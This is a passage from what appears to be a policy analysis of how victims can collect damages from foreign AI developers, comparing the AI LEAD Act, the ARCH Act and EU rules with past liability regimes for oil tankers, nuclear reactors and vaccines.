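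Taishan Gypsum, a manufacturer whose ultimate parent is owned by the Chinese state, at first ignored the case. In May 2010 Fallon entered a default judgment of $2.6 million for the owners of seven houses in Virginia. Taishan appeared the next month, on the last day it could appeal, and spent four years arguing that American courts had no jurisdiction over it. An appeals court rejected the argument in 2014, and Taishan again stopped taking part.

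In July 2014, after Taishan failed to attend a hearing about its assets, Fallon held it in contempt. He imposed a $40,000 penalty and barred Taishan and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it took part in the proceedings. Any company that broke the ban would owe 25 percent of its profits for the year of the violation. Taishan returned to the case in February 2015 and paid the judgment the following month. In 2019 it agreed to pay $248 million to settle a class action, and Fallon gave the settlement final approval in January 2020, more than ten years after the first suits.

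The $2.6 million judgment had been unpaid for almost five years, so the ban probably prompted payment. The ban threatened the American trade of a much larger group of companies, and would have had little effect on a group with no such trade. Knauf, which had a substantial American business throughout, settled eight years before Taishan did.

The victims still could not collect from the state-owned company at the top of the group. Fallon dismissed the claims against it in 2016 because a federal statute shields foreign states and the companies they own from many lawsuits. A Chinese developer with a state owner could use the same statute to protect its money.

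### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition service that it sells mainly to police. European regulators decided that it had broken data-protection law by collecting pictures of people in their countries. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and Italy also ordered it to appoint a representative in the European Union. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with its decision. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in September 2024, bringing the total to almost €96 million. None of the four regulators is known to have collected any of the money.

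Clearview's chief legal officer responded to the Dutch decision by saying that the company had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. Clearview did appeal in Britain, where the regulator fined it about £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned that fine in October 2023 for lack of jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal reversed the ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back.

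Clearview has been able to ignore these fines partly because a European regulator has no ordinary way to collect a fine from an American company in an American court. The model statutes in American states exclude penalties, and the Hague convention excludes administrative matters. A family with a damages judgment would have a better chance of collecting, but the company would be just as willing to ignore the judgment, because it harmed Europeans without needing anything from Europe.

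The Dutch regulator said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible, which would matter to any director who wanted to travel to Europe. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, with the same aim.

Americans also had trouble collecting from Clearview, even though a US court had jurisdiction over it. People who sued under state privacy laws accepted a 23 percent stake in the company instead of cash because it couldn't afford to pay them much. A judge approved the settlement in March 2025.

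### The AI LEAD Act's agent and its substitute defendant

Section 401 of the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a federal product-liability bill by U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would require a foreign developer to name an agent in the United States who can receive court papers before it makes an AI system available there. Section 402 would forbid a developer that has not done so from deploying any AI system in the country, and would let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction.

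An agent makes it quicker to start a lawsuit, since delivering court papers in China can take many months. But the bill does not treat naming an agent as consent to the jurisdiction of American courts. Congress could probably add such a provision, since the Supreme Court upheld the deemed-consent statute in *Fuld*. The bill also does not require the developer to keep any money in the country, post a bond or buy insurance. An injunction would worry a company with American customers, but not someone who had posted a model online and earned nothing from it.

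Under section 302, the deployer may owe everything the developer would have owed if the court has no power over the developer, the developer is insolvent, or victims have no other way to hold it to account. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer, but that right is worth very little in these cases. Lanphear of Reed Smith, which defends companies in product-liability suits, compares this with the European trend of spreading liability along the supply chain and thinks the bill is unlikely to pass as written.

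Holding a business liable for the foreign model it uses weakens the argument that strict liability would drive development abroad. Suppose an American company charges a business $1 million a year for its model, including $50,000 for the damages it expects to pay. A foreign rival that expects to pay no damages can offer an equally good and equally risky model for $950,000. If the business is liable for harm the rival's model causes, it should expect to pay $50,000 in damages itself, which cancels the savings. The business would have a reason to ask whether the foreign company could pay damages, and might refuse to buy from one that couldn't.

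However, the wording leaves a gap when a developer can pay but refuses. A rich Chinese developer could name an agent, lose in court and then not pay. Because that developer is a party to the lawsuit, the victims may not be able to use section 302 against the deployer. The section also tells the court to dismiss the deployer when the developer is a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and is not "insolvent or otherwise unable to satisfy any likely judgment". A court could treat money locked away in China as an inability to pay, but this developer is unwilling rather than unable. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, mentions only insolvency. The agent requirement could make the gap worse, because bringing a foreign developer that will never pay into court could release a deployer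 that would have paid. Congress could close the gap by letting victims turn to the deployer whenever they cannot collect from the developer.

The definition of a deployer, by contrast, is too broad. It covers anyone who uses or operates an AI system for personal or commercial purposes, so a dentist who runs a free foreign model on an office computer could owe what its developer would have owed. A criminal who downloads the same model and uses it to attack a hospital is also a deployer, and may be the only one. Under Section 302, the patients' families would have a defendant worth suing only if the criminal had instead rented the model from a company that could pay.

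### The European Union's chain of defendants

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's rules on defective products for anything marketed after 8 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A person can claim without proving carelessness for injury, for damage to property unless it is used only for work, and for the loss of data that isn't used for work at all. The product must be defective, though, and a producer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law has removed that defence.

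When the maker is outside the Union, the victim can go down a list:

1. the importer, or the maker's authorised representative in the Union
2. if there is neither, a company that handles at least two of the warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching of the product
3. if the victim can't identify any of these in the Union, a distributor who doesn't name one, or name its own supplier, within a month of being asked
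4. on similar terms, some online marketplaces

According to EUbusiness, the official aim is that a victim can always claim from someone inside the Union. Lawmakers wrote the list of possible defendants with parcels in mind, and it fits AI less well. If a Parisian subscribes directly to a chatbot that a company runs from Shenzhen, there may be no importer or distributor, and nobody packs or dispatches anything. The authorised representative is then the most likely defendant. The Union's AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint one, and that representative appears to fit the directive's definition. But the directive doesn't require representatives to hold assets or insurance, so a developer could appoint a small firm that would go bankrupt after the first serious claim.

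The directive often doesn't cover open-weight models, because it exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A European company that builds such a model into a product and sells it is liable for the product's defects as its maker. But when a criminal runs the model himself, the directive gives victims no such company to sue. It does allow governments to set up compensation schemes for victims who have no one to claim from, preferably without using public money.

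### What the ARCH Act's exemptions do

Unlike the AI LEAD Act, the ARCH Act exempts deployers, distributors, cloud hosts and end users who are independent of the developer. The Future of Life Institute says in the bill's findings that developers use contracts to shift liability to businesses that have little ability to test a model, and that no deployer could absorb or insure a loss of this size.

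Both points are reasonable when victims can collect from the developer. When they cannot, they have nobody else to sue under the Act. Suppose an American cloud company hosts a Chinese open-weight model, a customer uses it to disable a power grid, and no court can collect from the Chinese developer. The cloud company owes nothing under the Act. Victims could still sue it for negligence if, for example, it ignored warnings about the customer, but they would have to prove carelessness, which the Act was meant to spare them.

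The Act also makes American developers liable for some models built abroad. Every frontier developer in the "chain of development" is liable for the whole loss, and the chain includes the developer of any model from which another was derived by fine-tuning or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). This applies whether or not the first developer agreed. If a Chinese company distilled an American model without permission and the result caused a catastrophe in Ohio, victims could sue the American developer for the whole loss. The American company could argue that its contribution was too remote, a defence the Act allows, or seek a share from the Chinese company if it could find a court to order one.

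This gives victims someone to sue, but it makes displacement worse, because a developer that can be held liable pays for its own disasters and perhaps for some of its rival's. A stand-in rule limited to large companies that sell access to other people's models would put the cost on businesses that choose which models to offer and could decline to host one whose maker had no assets within reach. It would also keep the Act's protection for hospitals and small firms.

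### Insurance, bans, trade measures and treaties

Apart from extending liability to others, governments can put pressure on a foreign developer in several ways, most of which depend on how much the developer values the market. Suppose a foreign company earns $30 million a year from American customers and expects to do so for ten years. At 5 percent interest, that income is worth about $230 million today. If American victims win $100 million, the company will pay to stay in the market, but if they win $1 billion, it does better to leave. Threatening a developer's access to the market therefore works well for collecting moderate damages but poorly for collecting catastrophic ones, which are the only kind the ARCH Act covers.

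Compulsory insurance partly solves this by collecting in advance. If the company had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, cover would cost $1 million a year plus the insurer's expenses and profit. A company earning $30 million would pay several times that premium to keep its customers, and after a disaster the victims would collect from the insurer. American drivers who enter Mexico already need liability cover from a Mexican insurer for the same reason. The insurer must have assets in the jurisdiction. Because cover has a limit, insurance wouldn't pay the full cost of the largest disasters. The jurisdiction would also have to ban uninsured developers, which would affect only those that sell there.

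Bans work less well on software than on plasterboard. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company said it didn't operate in Italy and European law didn't apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models and run them. The order also would not have stopped someone abroad from using the models to attack an Italian hospital.

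Trade measures and sanctions reach further, because they can hurt a developer that has no customers in the country imposing them. A national government can restrict the advanced chips that a foreign laboratory buys, put tariffs on other goods from its country, or freeze its assets and forbid banks to deal with it. The United States has had a sanctions programme for malicious hacking since 2015. These measures don't compensate victims, however, and their size depends more on diplomacy than on the harm done. The other country can also retaliate, and an American state cannot impose such measures on its own.

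A treaty could bring foreign developers under a common scheme, and nuclear power offers a model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes how the Paris Convention makes a reactor's operator strictly liable and shields others from claims, much as the ARCH Act does with developers. The convention also requires at least €700 million to be available from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its government and €300 million from member states jointly, whereas the ARCH Act does not guarantee any funds.

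Tran doubts that the scheme would transfer easily to AI. A reactor has one operator, whereas many companies may have shaped an AI system, and some of them are too small to carry the risk. Using public money could leave taxpayers bearing the losses while companies keep the profits. The nuclear treaties also had gaps in membership. Until the late 1980s, members of the Paris Convention and the separate Vienna Convention had no duty to each other's victims, and China belonged to neither. The countries willing to join an AI liability treaty are probably those whose courts would already be the easiest to work with.

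The table shows how far each measure is likely to reach.

| Measure | Foreign developer with local customers | Foreign publisher of open-weight models, with no local sales | Foreign developer whose agent or user attacks from abroad, with no local sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment against the developer | Up to its local assets and the value of the market | Little, unless its home courts cooperate | Little, unless its home courts cooperate |
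| Compulsory insurance | Good, up to the limit of the cover | Only if hosts may offer insured models alone | None |
| Liability of deployers or importers | Good | Good for hosted or built-in copies, none for private downloads | None |
| Exclusion from the market | Good for moderate sums | Weak, because copies remain available | None |
| Trade measures and sanctions | Good, but only for a national government | Some, if it needs foreign chips, banks or investors | Some, on the same condition |
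| Treaty | Good, if its country joins | Good, if its country joins | Good, if its country joins |

### Developers that sell nothing in the jurisdiction

People who favour strict liability often argue, as the EA Forum commenter did against Abungu, that no AI company can afford to abandon the United States or the European Union. The argument works for companies with customers there, which are the ones that could take business away from developers under the rule. A foreign company that wants to win American customers with a cheaper model has to enter the American market, and the government can require insurance or an agent with assets as a condition of entry.

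The argument fails for a developer with no sales in Ohio, because it loses nothing by being excluded. Such a laboratory might publish its models to gain prestige, sell only in its own country or work for its own military. If it also has no assets within reach, its expected payment is zero whether the harm in Ohio is $1 million or $100 billion. Even if it is rich at home, it is then in the position of Shavell's judgment-proof injurer.

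Strict liability and negligence give the same result for such a developer, since it pays under neither. The choice between them matters only through its effect on developers who do pay for harm. Strict liability could raise those developers' costs enough that some of their customers switch to models the laboratory gives away, or slow their work enough that the laboratory gains ground. A rule that holds deployers liable would cover those customers if they were businesses with money, but no liability rule in the United States would address the laboratory's gains.

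## Three industries in which one country tightened liability alone

Shipowners, reactor makers and drug companies have each warned a government that they would stop supplying its country if liability for accidents there became too expensive. Some did stop. Each country's loss depended mainly on how much the sellers needed its business and on who could replace them.

### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

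In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which makes a tanker's owner and operator strictly liable for a spill in American waters. The only defences are an act of war, an act of God, and the act of an unrelated third party, according to a study summarised in Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Owners Copy with OPA, But* (1992).

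Most shipping countries followed international conventions that capped shipowners' liability. The House of Representatives wanted the United States to join an updated version, but the Senate objected that it would interfere with state liability laws. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Solons Reject Tanker Accord, Boycott Grows*, the two chambers agreed to declare that joining was in the country's best interests, but not to require it.

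The Act's own cap is $120 million for a tanker of 100,000 tons, up from $14 million under the old federal limit. The cap does not apply if the owner or crew broke a federal safety rule or were grossly negligent, and the 1992 study predicted that it would not limit liability for most spills. The Act also lets states add their own liability. *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* (Price, 1991) reports that only six of the 24 coastal states limited damages, so owners faced unlimited liability in most of them.

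This was a harm-based rule. It applied to foreign and American ships alike, so an owner could not avoid it by registering a ship in Liberia or moving the head office to London.

Oil companies began boycotting American ports before the bill passed. In June 1990 Shell barred its tankers from every American port except the Louisiana Offshore Oil Port, a terminal about 18 miles offshore. The French oil company Elf did the same. Petrofina of Belgium and A.P. Moller of Denmark, which had 40 tankers, said they would also withdraw, and Teekay, which managed about 53, thought its clients probably would. Price describes a common fear that the companies with the most to lose would leave and be replaced by those with the least to lose. Critics of strict liability for AI now make nearly the same prediction.

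Some owners carried out the threat. In 1991 Shell announced that it would cut its fleet from 90 tankers to 50 and stop carrying most other companies' oil. A.P. Moller complained that oil companies were withdrawing their own ships and leaving independent shipowners with the risk. Other owners put each tanker into a separate company, so that victims of a spill could collect only from the company that owned the ship.

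Most owners stayed in the American trade, however. The 1992 study, which the Petroleum Industry Research Foundation wrote for the Department of Energy, found that the large oil companies had mostly recommitted themselves to that trade and were inspecting hired ships more thoroughly. It put the average cost of the federal and state laws at about 6 cents a barrel, when oil sold for roughly $20. It also found "the exact opposite" of the inferior ships and uncaring owners that critics had feared.

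### The insurers' refusal in 1994

Insurers made a more serious threat. From 28 December 1994, a tanker needed a new certificate showing that someone would pay for a spill up to the federal limit. Most owners bought their pollution cover from protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by shipowners. The Coast Guard required guarantors to let victims claim from them directly, and the clubs refused. As guarantors, they would lose defences they normally had, such as the right to reject a claim if the shipowner was insolvent.

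Oil & Gas Journal's *Deadline Near for Compliance with U.S. Oil Spill Liability Rule* (1994) reports that shipping companies warned of a "train wreck" in which maritime trade with the United States would cease. The Coast Guard expected other guarantors to appear. It estimated that their guarantees could cost up to seven times the clubs' existing surcharge, or less than two-fifths of a cent per gallon of gasoline.

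Two new Bermuda companies, First Line and Shoreline, gave the Coast Guard the guarantees that the clubs would not, while the clubs went on insuring spills. The Royal Gazette's *Bermuda firms backing half of all tankers carrying oil to US* reports that the two companies came to back 53 percent of the tanker certificates. One club, West P&I, told its members in *OPA 90* (1994) that it still would not act as a guarantor, but that its managers would help those who wanted to trade with the United States.

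Two years later, the managers of three clubs helped set up another guarantor, SIGCo, which replaced First Line, according to UK P&I Club's *Circular 4/98* (1998). Mulrenan's *Shoreline still free of claims* (1998) reports that Shoreline had not yet received a claim and that the price of guarantees had fallen sharply as competitors entered.

The new guarantors also gave owners a reason to use better ships. A draft price list from 1994 set the charge at 76 cents per ton for a voyage by the oldest crude carriers and 19 cents for a nearly new double-hulled ship carrying refined products. Shavell's condition for compulsory insurance to work is that insurers can observe care. This condition was easier to meet for tankers than it would be for AI, because an insurer can check a ship's age and hull in a register but would find it much harder to inspect a developer's care with a model.

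### Imports, spills and the state of the law since

American crude imports were 5.9 million barrels a day in 1990 and 7.2 million in 1995, the first year of the new certificates. A Department of Energy table shows them reaching 10.1 million by 2004. Imports might have grown faster under the old law, but the boycott caused no visible drop.

Spills fell at the same time. Oil & Gas Journal's *Decline Listed for Spills off the U.S* (1992) reports that major tanker spills released 55,000 gallons in 1991, compared with an average of 3.4 million gallons a year from 1978 to 1991. One good year is weak evidence, because eight very large spills accounted for almost three quarters of the oil lost over that period. But the decline lasted, and the Congressional Research Service (2009) found that the volume spilled from tankers dropped significantly after 1990, even though imports had grown.

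Liability doesn't explain the whole decline in spills, because the Act also phased in double hulls and required spill response plans. Homan and Steiner (2007) concluded from a statistical analysis that both liability and double hulls reduced the number of spills. Many companies would also have become more careful after seeing what the Exxon Valdez spill cost Exxon.

Congress raised the liability limits in 2006 rather than soften the law to bring the boycotters back. The new limits were $3,000 per ton for single-hulled tankers and $1,900 per ton for other tankers, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*. Congress also strengthened the requirement to adjust the limits for inflation. It has relaxed the tanker limits only in small ways, such as for ships that carry only vegetable oil or animal fat. States can still impose unlimited liability.

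### What the tanker boycott suggests about AI

Unlimited liability was the main cause of the boycott. The companies gave it as their reason, and they announced their decisions as Congress was settling the bill. Some owners partly withdrew, and their cargoes went to others. The one-ship companies were a kind of relocation on paper that put assets out of victims' reach without moving any ships. The trade as a whole lost almost no activity, so there was little for careless outsiders to pick up.

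The evidence on who replaced the departing owners is less clear. An official of Intertanko, the independent tanker owners' association, said in 1994 that more owners had been willing to sail to the United States than Intertanko had expected, but that some of the companies that left the industry were wealthy and ran good ships. Still, the Tanker Advisory Center's average quality rating for tankers serving American waters rose slightly between early 1989 and early 1992. Losing some good operators apparently didn't lower the average, because the remaining owners improved and oil companies stopped hiring the worst ships.

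The study for the Department of Energy also found that conflicting state regulations had so far changed where companies sent their ships more than the federal Act had. That fits Weil's distinction between differences in what companies must do and differences in how much they must pay for damage.

Tanker owners needed the American market, which accounted for about a third of the world's seaborne oil trade, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. AI developers with many American customers would be in a similar position under a national law, though less so under a single state's law.

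The comparison with tankers fails when an AI model causes harm in a country where it isn't sold. Tanker owners who left the American market also removed the risk that their ships would pollute the American coast, and the Coast Guard could turn back any ship without a certificate. A foreign model can cause harm in Ohio without passing through a port where officials could check for a certificate.

Even for developers who sell in the country, copying the tanker law would take more than strict liability. Tanker owners who insured themselves had to show tangible assets in the United States, within reach of American courts. The ARCH Act has no such requirement. The tanker scheme's coverage was also limited. A Greek shipowner told Congress that if an independent owner with few assets had owned the Exxon Valdez, the spill would have used up $700 million of insurance and the whole $1 billion federal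 cleanup fund, and left huge losses unpaid. The ARCH Act's thresholds start at about that scale.

### Reactor suppliers and India's law of 2010

India's Parliament debated its nuclear liability bill in the summer of 2010, weeks after a court in Bhopal sentenced seven former managers of Union Carbide's Indian company to two years in prison for the gas disaster. The bill became the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act, which made the operator of a reactor strictly liable to victims of an accident. It capped that liability at 15 billion rupees, about $320 million at the time, and made the central government responsible for losses above the cap.

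Under most international practice, a reactor's manufacturer owes the operator nothing after an accident unless it agreed to pay in the contract or someone caused the accident on purpose. India's Section 17(b) also let the operator recover the compensation it had paid from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard services had led to the accident. Mondaq's *SHANTI Act 2025* explains that the operator had this right even if the contract did not mention it. Another section preserved claims under other Indian laws, and suppliers feared that victims might use it to sue them directly for unlimited damages.

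American suppliers said they would not sell on those terms. In 2015 General Electric's chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt, ruled out investing in Indian nuclear power under the existing law. Westinghouse, the other large American reactor maker, had an Indian site reserved for its reactors but signed no contract to build them. The French company Areva signed a framework agreement in December 2010 for reactors at Jaitapur, on India's west coast. The utility EDF later took over the project, which still had no final contract when India replaced the law 15 years after the agreement.

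Russia's state nuclear company kept building reactors in India after the 2010 Act. Its first two, at Kudankulam, fell under an earlier agreement between the governments that exempted the supplier from liability. The two sides argued for years over whether the Act covered later reactors. They signed an agreement for two more in 2014, and construction began in 2017. Work on another pair started in 2021.

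The Indian government tried to reassure the other suppliers without changing the Act. In 2015 it announced an insurance pool of 15 billion rupees and argued that the law allowed but did not require the operator to claim against suppliers. In 2016 India joined an international convention that provides extra compensation after a nuclear accident. That June, Westinghouse and India's state operator agreed to start preparatory work on six reactors and aimed to finalize the contract within a year. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, after huge cost overruns on reactors in Georgia and South Carolina.

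That sequence makes it hard to blame liability alone. General Electric did refuse because of the law, but Westinghouse was willing to go ahead in 2016, which suggests that the reassurances had eased its worries before its finances collapsed. At Jaitapur, local people protested against the plant, especially after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and projects using the same French design ran years late in Finland and Normandy. India also barred private companies from operating reactors, and World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* calls the liability law a "second barrier" in addition to that ban.

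No serious accident at an Indian power reactor has tested whether the Act made suppliers more careful. The Act's effect on reactor supply may have made people less safe in another way. India gets most of its electricity from coal, and coal smoke kills far more people per unit of power than nuclear plants do. The reactors that American and French companies didn't build might have replaced some of that coal, though they might also have been delayed as long as the ones in Finland and Normandy.

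India eventually relaxed its rules on supplier liability. A new law received presidential assent on 20 December 2025, replacing the 2010 Act and ending the government's monopoly on nuclear power generation (Sharma, 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). The operator can now recover from a supplier only if the contract says so or someone intended the damage. The bill deleted the whole clause on defective equipment (The Wire, *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers*). The change came during difficult trade talks in which the United States was asking for more business for American companies.

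*Back in Play*, from the American think tank CSIS, says American companies can now compete for Indian reactor orders, but that renewable power with storage is still cheaper than new nuclear plants in most cases. If orders remain scarce under the new law, that will be further evidence that liability was only part of the problem.

### Why reactor makers could refuse

The American companies withdrew before starting work. India had bought no American power reactor since the 1960s, so General Electric lost no existing revenue by refusing to sell, while accepting the terms might have encouraged other countries to ask for the same. The Russian company had government backing and an earlier agreement that favoured it. The Act therefore burdened some suppliers more than others, which is the first condition for the objection to strict liability for AI to hold. Few projects moved between suppliers, though,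 because Russia was already building at Kudankulam and doesn't appear to have taken over the sites meant for the others.

For an AI developer, the closest parallel is a small jurisdiction with a tough law and few paying customers. The developer might stop selling there for the same reason General Electric refused to sell reactors in India. That refusal removed any chance that General Electric's reactors would contaminate India. But if an AI developer blocks users in a small country, someone could still use its model to attack that country's hospitals, and the developer may still owe damages.

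Reactor makers also objected to paying for accidents at plants that other people ran. The same objection arises when a criminal misuses an AI model. India's law made the operator pay first and then let it seek compensation from the supplier. The ARCH Act would make developers the first and often the only defendants, so they would have more to object to than India's suppliers did.

### American vaccine makers in the 1980s

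American courts tightened vaccine makers' liability case by case, without a new statute. From 1968, federal appeals courts held that companies supplying polio vaccine for mass immunisation had to ensure that recipients were warned of its small risks. A company that failed to do this could be strictly liable for an injury even if the vaccine was properly made. Several other countries, including West Germany and Britain, set up public schemes to compensate people injured by vaccines, while Americans mostly had to sue.

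In 1976, the government wanted to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu, but insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. The companies then threatened for the first time to withhold a vaccine unless they were protected from liability. Within months, Congress agreed that claimants would sue the federal government instead.

The larger crisis concerned the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, known as DTP. In 1982 a television documentary blamed its whooping-cough component for brain damage in children. The Supreme Court reported in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that parents filed only nine suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. It also reported that one manufacturer, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

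Two of the three companies supplying DTP vaccine to the American market stopped in 1984. Lederle, the third, then had production problems, and in December the Centers for Disease Control advised doctors to postpone some booster doses so that babies could get their first ones. Connaught, one of the two that had stopped, returned the next year. The price private doctors paid for a dose rose from about 37 cents in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, and Lederle said that roughly $8 of that was to cover liability.

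Higher liability did not obviously make the whooping-cough vaccine safer. American babies did not routinely get a version with fewer side effects until the 1990s, although Japan had used one since 1981. The vaccine probably did not cause the most serious injuries in the lawsuits. Doctors gave it to nearly every child at an age when some epilepsies first appear, and a 2006 study found that 11 of 14 children with brain damage attributed to the vaccine had a genetic form of epilepsy. Manufacturers could not have prevented those cases, but a jury could easily blame the vaccine for them.

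Congress softened the rule in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Families must first claim from a federal fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays for listed injuries without proof of fault. They can reject the award and sue, but manufacturers are not liable for unavoidable side effects if the vaccine was properly made and carried proper warnings. After the fund opened in 1988, claims moved to it and lawsuits against manufacturers fell sharply.

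### Which AI rules would resemble the vaccine suits

Liability was the main cause of the price rise and a large part of the reason for the exits. But vaccines also earned drug companies little, and several manufacturers had left the business before the DTP suits became common. Companies kept leaving after 1986. In 2001 and 2002 the country ran short of most of the recommended childhood vaccines, partly because Wyeth had stopped making some of them.

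The companies that left stopped selling vaccines, and no supplier exempt from the liability rule took their business. A foreign manufacturer needed an American licence to sell its vaccine, and then faced the same juries. Unlike a foreign AI laboratory, it couldn't supply Americans cheaply while ignoring their courts.

Drug companies could give up a vaccine because they had income from other products. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to their models, so they could not do the same. Google is more like the drug companies, since it could stop offering its models in one state and keep most of its income there, which comes from advertising.

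If nobody sells a whooping cough vaccine, it can't injure anyone, but children who miss it can catch the disease. An AI developer's withdrawal could do similar harm. If the developers with the best security tools stopped selling in Ohio, its hospitals would have weaker defences against attacks from outside.

The DTP suits are a better guide to proposals like the AI LEAD Act than to the ARCH Act. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and some of them will become ill or kill themselves regardless of what the chatbot did, so courts would again struggle to determine what caused the harm. A developer could then owe money for harm that no safety measure would have prevented, and withdrawing the product would be one of the few ways to reduce that liability. Investigators would probably find it easier to establish whether an AI agent had shut down a power grid, and the ARCH Act's thresholds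 would exclude everyday claims.

The 1986 scheme may also be hard to copy. Tran questions whether governments should use public money to cover the risks of a private technology that doesn't clearly provide a public good the way vaccination does. A tax on developers, like the one on each dose of vaccine, would partly answer that objection. But only companies that sell in the country would pay it, and the rate would have to reflect a catastrophe that has never happened.

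## Statistical studies of liability, location and who does the dangerous work

The histories of tankers, reactors and vaccines each follow one industry through one change in the law, which makes it hard to separate the effect of liability from other causes. Economists have tried to isolate that effect by comparing many states, industries or firms. Their studies cover chemical plants, factories, medical devices and phone apps, not AI developers, but they quantify several of the claims behind the objection.

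### Dangerous work and firms that cannot pay

In 1973 the large American company Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the firm's plant floor, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million but never collected the fine, because by then the firm was worth $32. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, cite the case as a sign that rich companies may hand risky work to judgment-proof ones.

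Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behaviour by analysing the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980. In the early 1970s the law grew stricter about diseases that workers develop long after they handle dangerous substances. A small firm can avoid paying for these diseases by handing its profits to its owners and closing before anyone falls ill. Ringleb and Wiggins found that many small firms had entered the industries with the highest potential liability, and they suspected that larger companies were shedding their hazardous tasks.

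Their analysis counts firms, not accidents, so it can't show that the newcomers were more careless. It also doesn't track whether particular tasks moved from large companies to small ones. In 1970 Congress also set up new federal regulation of workplace safety, and regulators excused small firms from some of the duties, which would have encouraged them to enter hazardous industries even if liability had stayed the same.

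Alberini and Austin used reports to the EPA to compare the number of people injured in chemical spills in each state from 1987 to 1995. They could study harm directly because states changed their liability rules at different times. In 1987, 27 states held polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. By 1995, 40 did, and the others still had to prove negligence.

States with strict liability recorded more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it, and still about 40 percent more after an adjustment for permanent differences between states. These figures don't show that strict liability causes injuries, because a state may adopt it in response to a lot of spills. Suppose a state with 100 injuries a year adopts strict liability and gets the number down to 80, while its neighbour keeps negligence and has 40. The stricter state still has twice as many injuries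 as its neighbour, even though the law cut its injuries by a fifth.

To deal with this, Alberini and Austin first estimated how likely each state was to adopt strict liability. States with more spills and injuries in the previous year were more likely to adopt it. When they used that estimated likelihood in their calculation in place of the law itself, strict liability was associated with about half as many injuries.

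That correction relies heavily on the previous year's spills, and a state with leaky plants last year probably has leaky plants this year, whatever its law. A separate calculation, limited to the states with strict liability, found a smaller effect, with injuries falling by about 2 percent for each year the law had been in force. Part of that decline could be due to a national improvement in safety, which this calculation did not account for.

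Plant size also mattered. In states that used negligence, a 1 percent increase in the number of plants with at least 20 employees was associated with about 1.7 percent more injuries, while the number of smaller plants had no clear effect. In states with strict liability, a 1 percent increase in the number of small plants was associated with about 1.2 percent more injuries, while the number of large plants had no clear effect. Alberini and Austin interpret this as evidence that large companies had passed risky work to small ones.

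Large plants may instead have become safer under strict liability while small ones, with less to lose, did not. States with many small plants also tend to have many large ones, so their effects are hard to separate, and the estimate for large plants changes sign from one version of the calculation to the next. Alberini and Austin (2002), the journal version of the study, again found that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of releases, and that small firms had more of them in the strict states. But they added that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, which doesn't fit the rush of new firms that Ringleb and Wiggins described.

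These findings partly support the objection, because strict liability probably does leave more of the remaining danger with firms that can't pay. But if the corrected estimates are even roughly right, total harm still fell.

### Parent companies and compulsory insurance

A company can also keep dangerous work in a subsidiary and rely on the legal separation between the two. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent company doesn't have to pay for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution merely because it controls the subsidiary, but does have to pay if it ran the polluting plant itself. The decision strengthened the protection of some parent companies but not others. *The Limits of Limited Liability*, a 2018 draft by Akey and Appel, compared the two groups and estimated that subsidiaries of the newly protected parents increased their toxic emissions by 10 percent.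 Share prices of the parents that gained most from the ruling rose by more than 1 percent beyond what the market's movements would have predicted.

The ARCH Act makes nearly the same distinction between parents that manage the AI work and passive investors. A rich company could therefore finance a laboratory, leave the laboratory's managers to run it, and lose no more than its investment after a catastrophe. Akey and Appel's result suggests that laboratories owned in this way would take less care.

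Texas tried to fix the judgment-proof problem in oil and gas drilling with a 2001 law that required drillers to buy insurance for damage their own assets wouldn't cover. Insurers based each driller's premium on its safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. Judson Boomhower compared how small and large drillers responded. He found that small drillers became cleaner and produced less, and that most of the production they gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records.

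In the break-even formula, *k* was below 1 for Texas, so displacement made the industry safer. But the insurance requirement covered every driller in the state, and drillers could not work Texan oil fields from abroad. The finding supports compulsory insurance for AI developers that sell in a jurisdiction, but has little relevance to those that don't.

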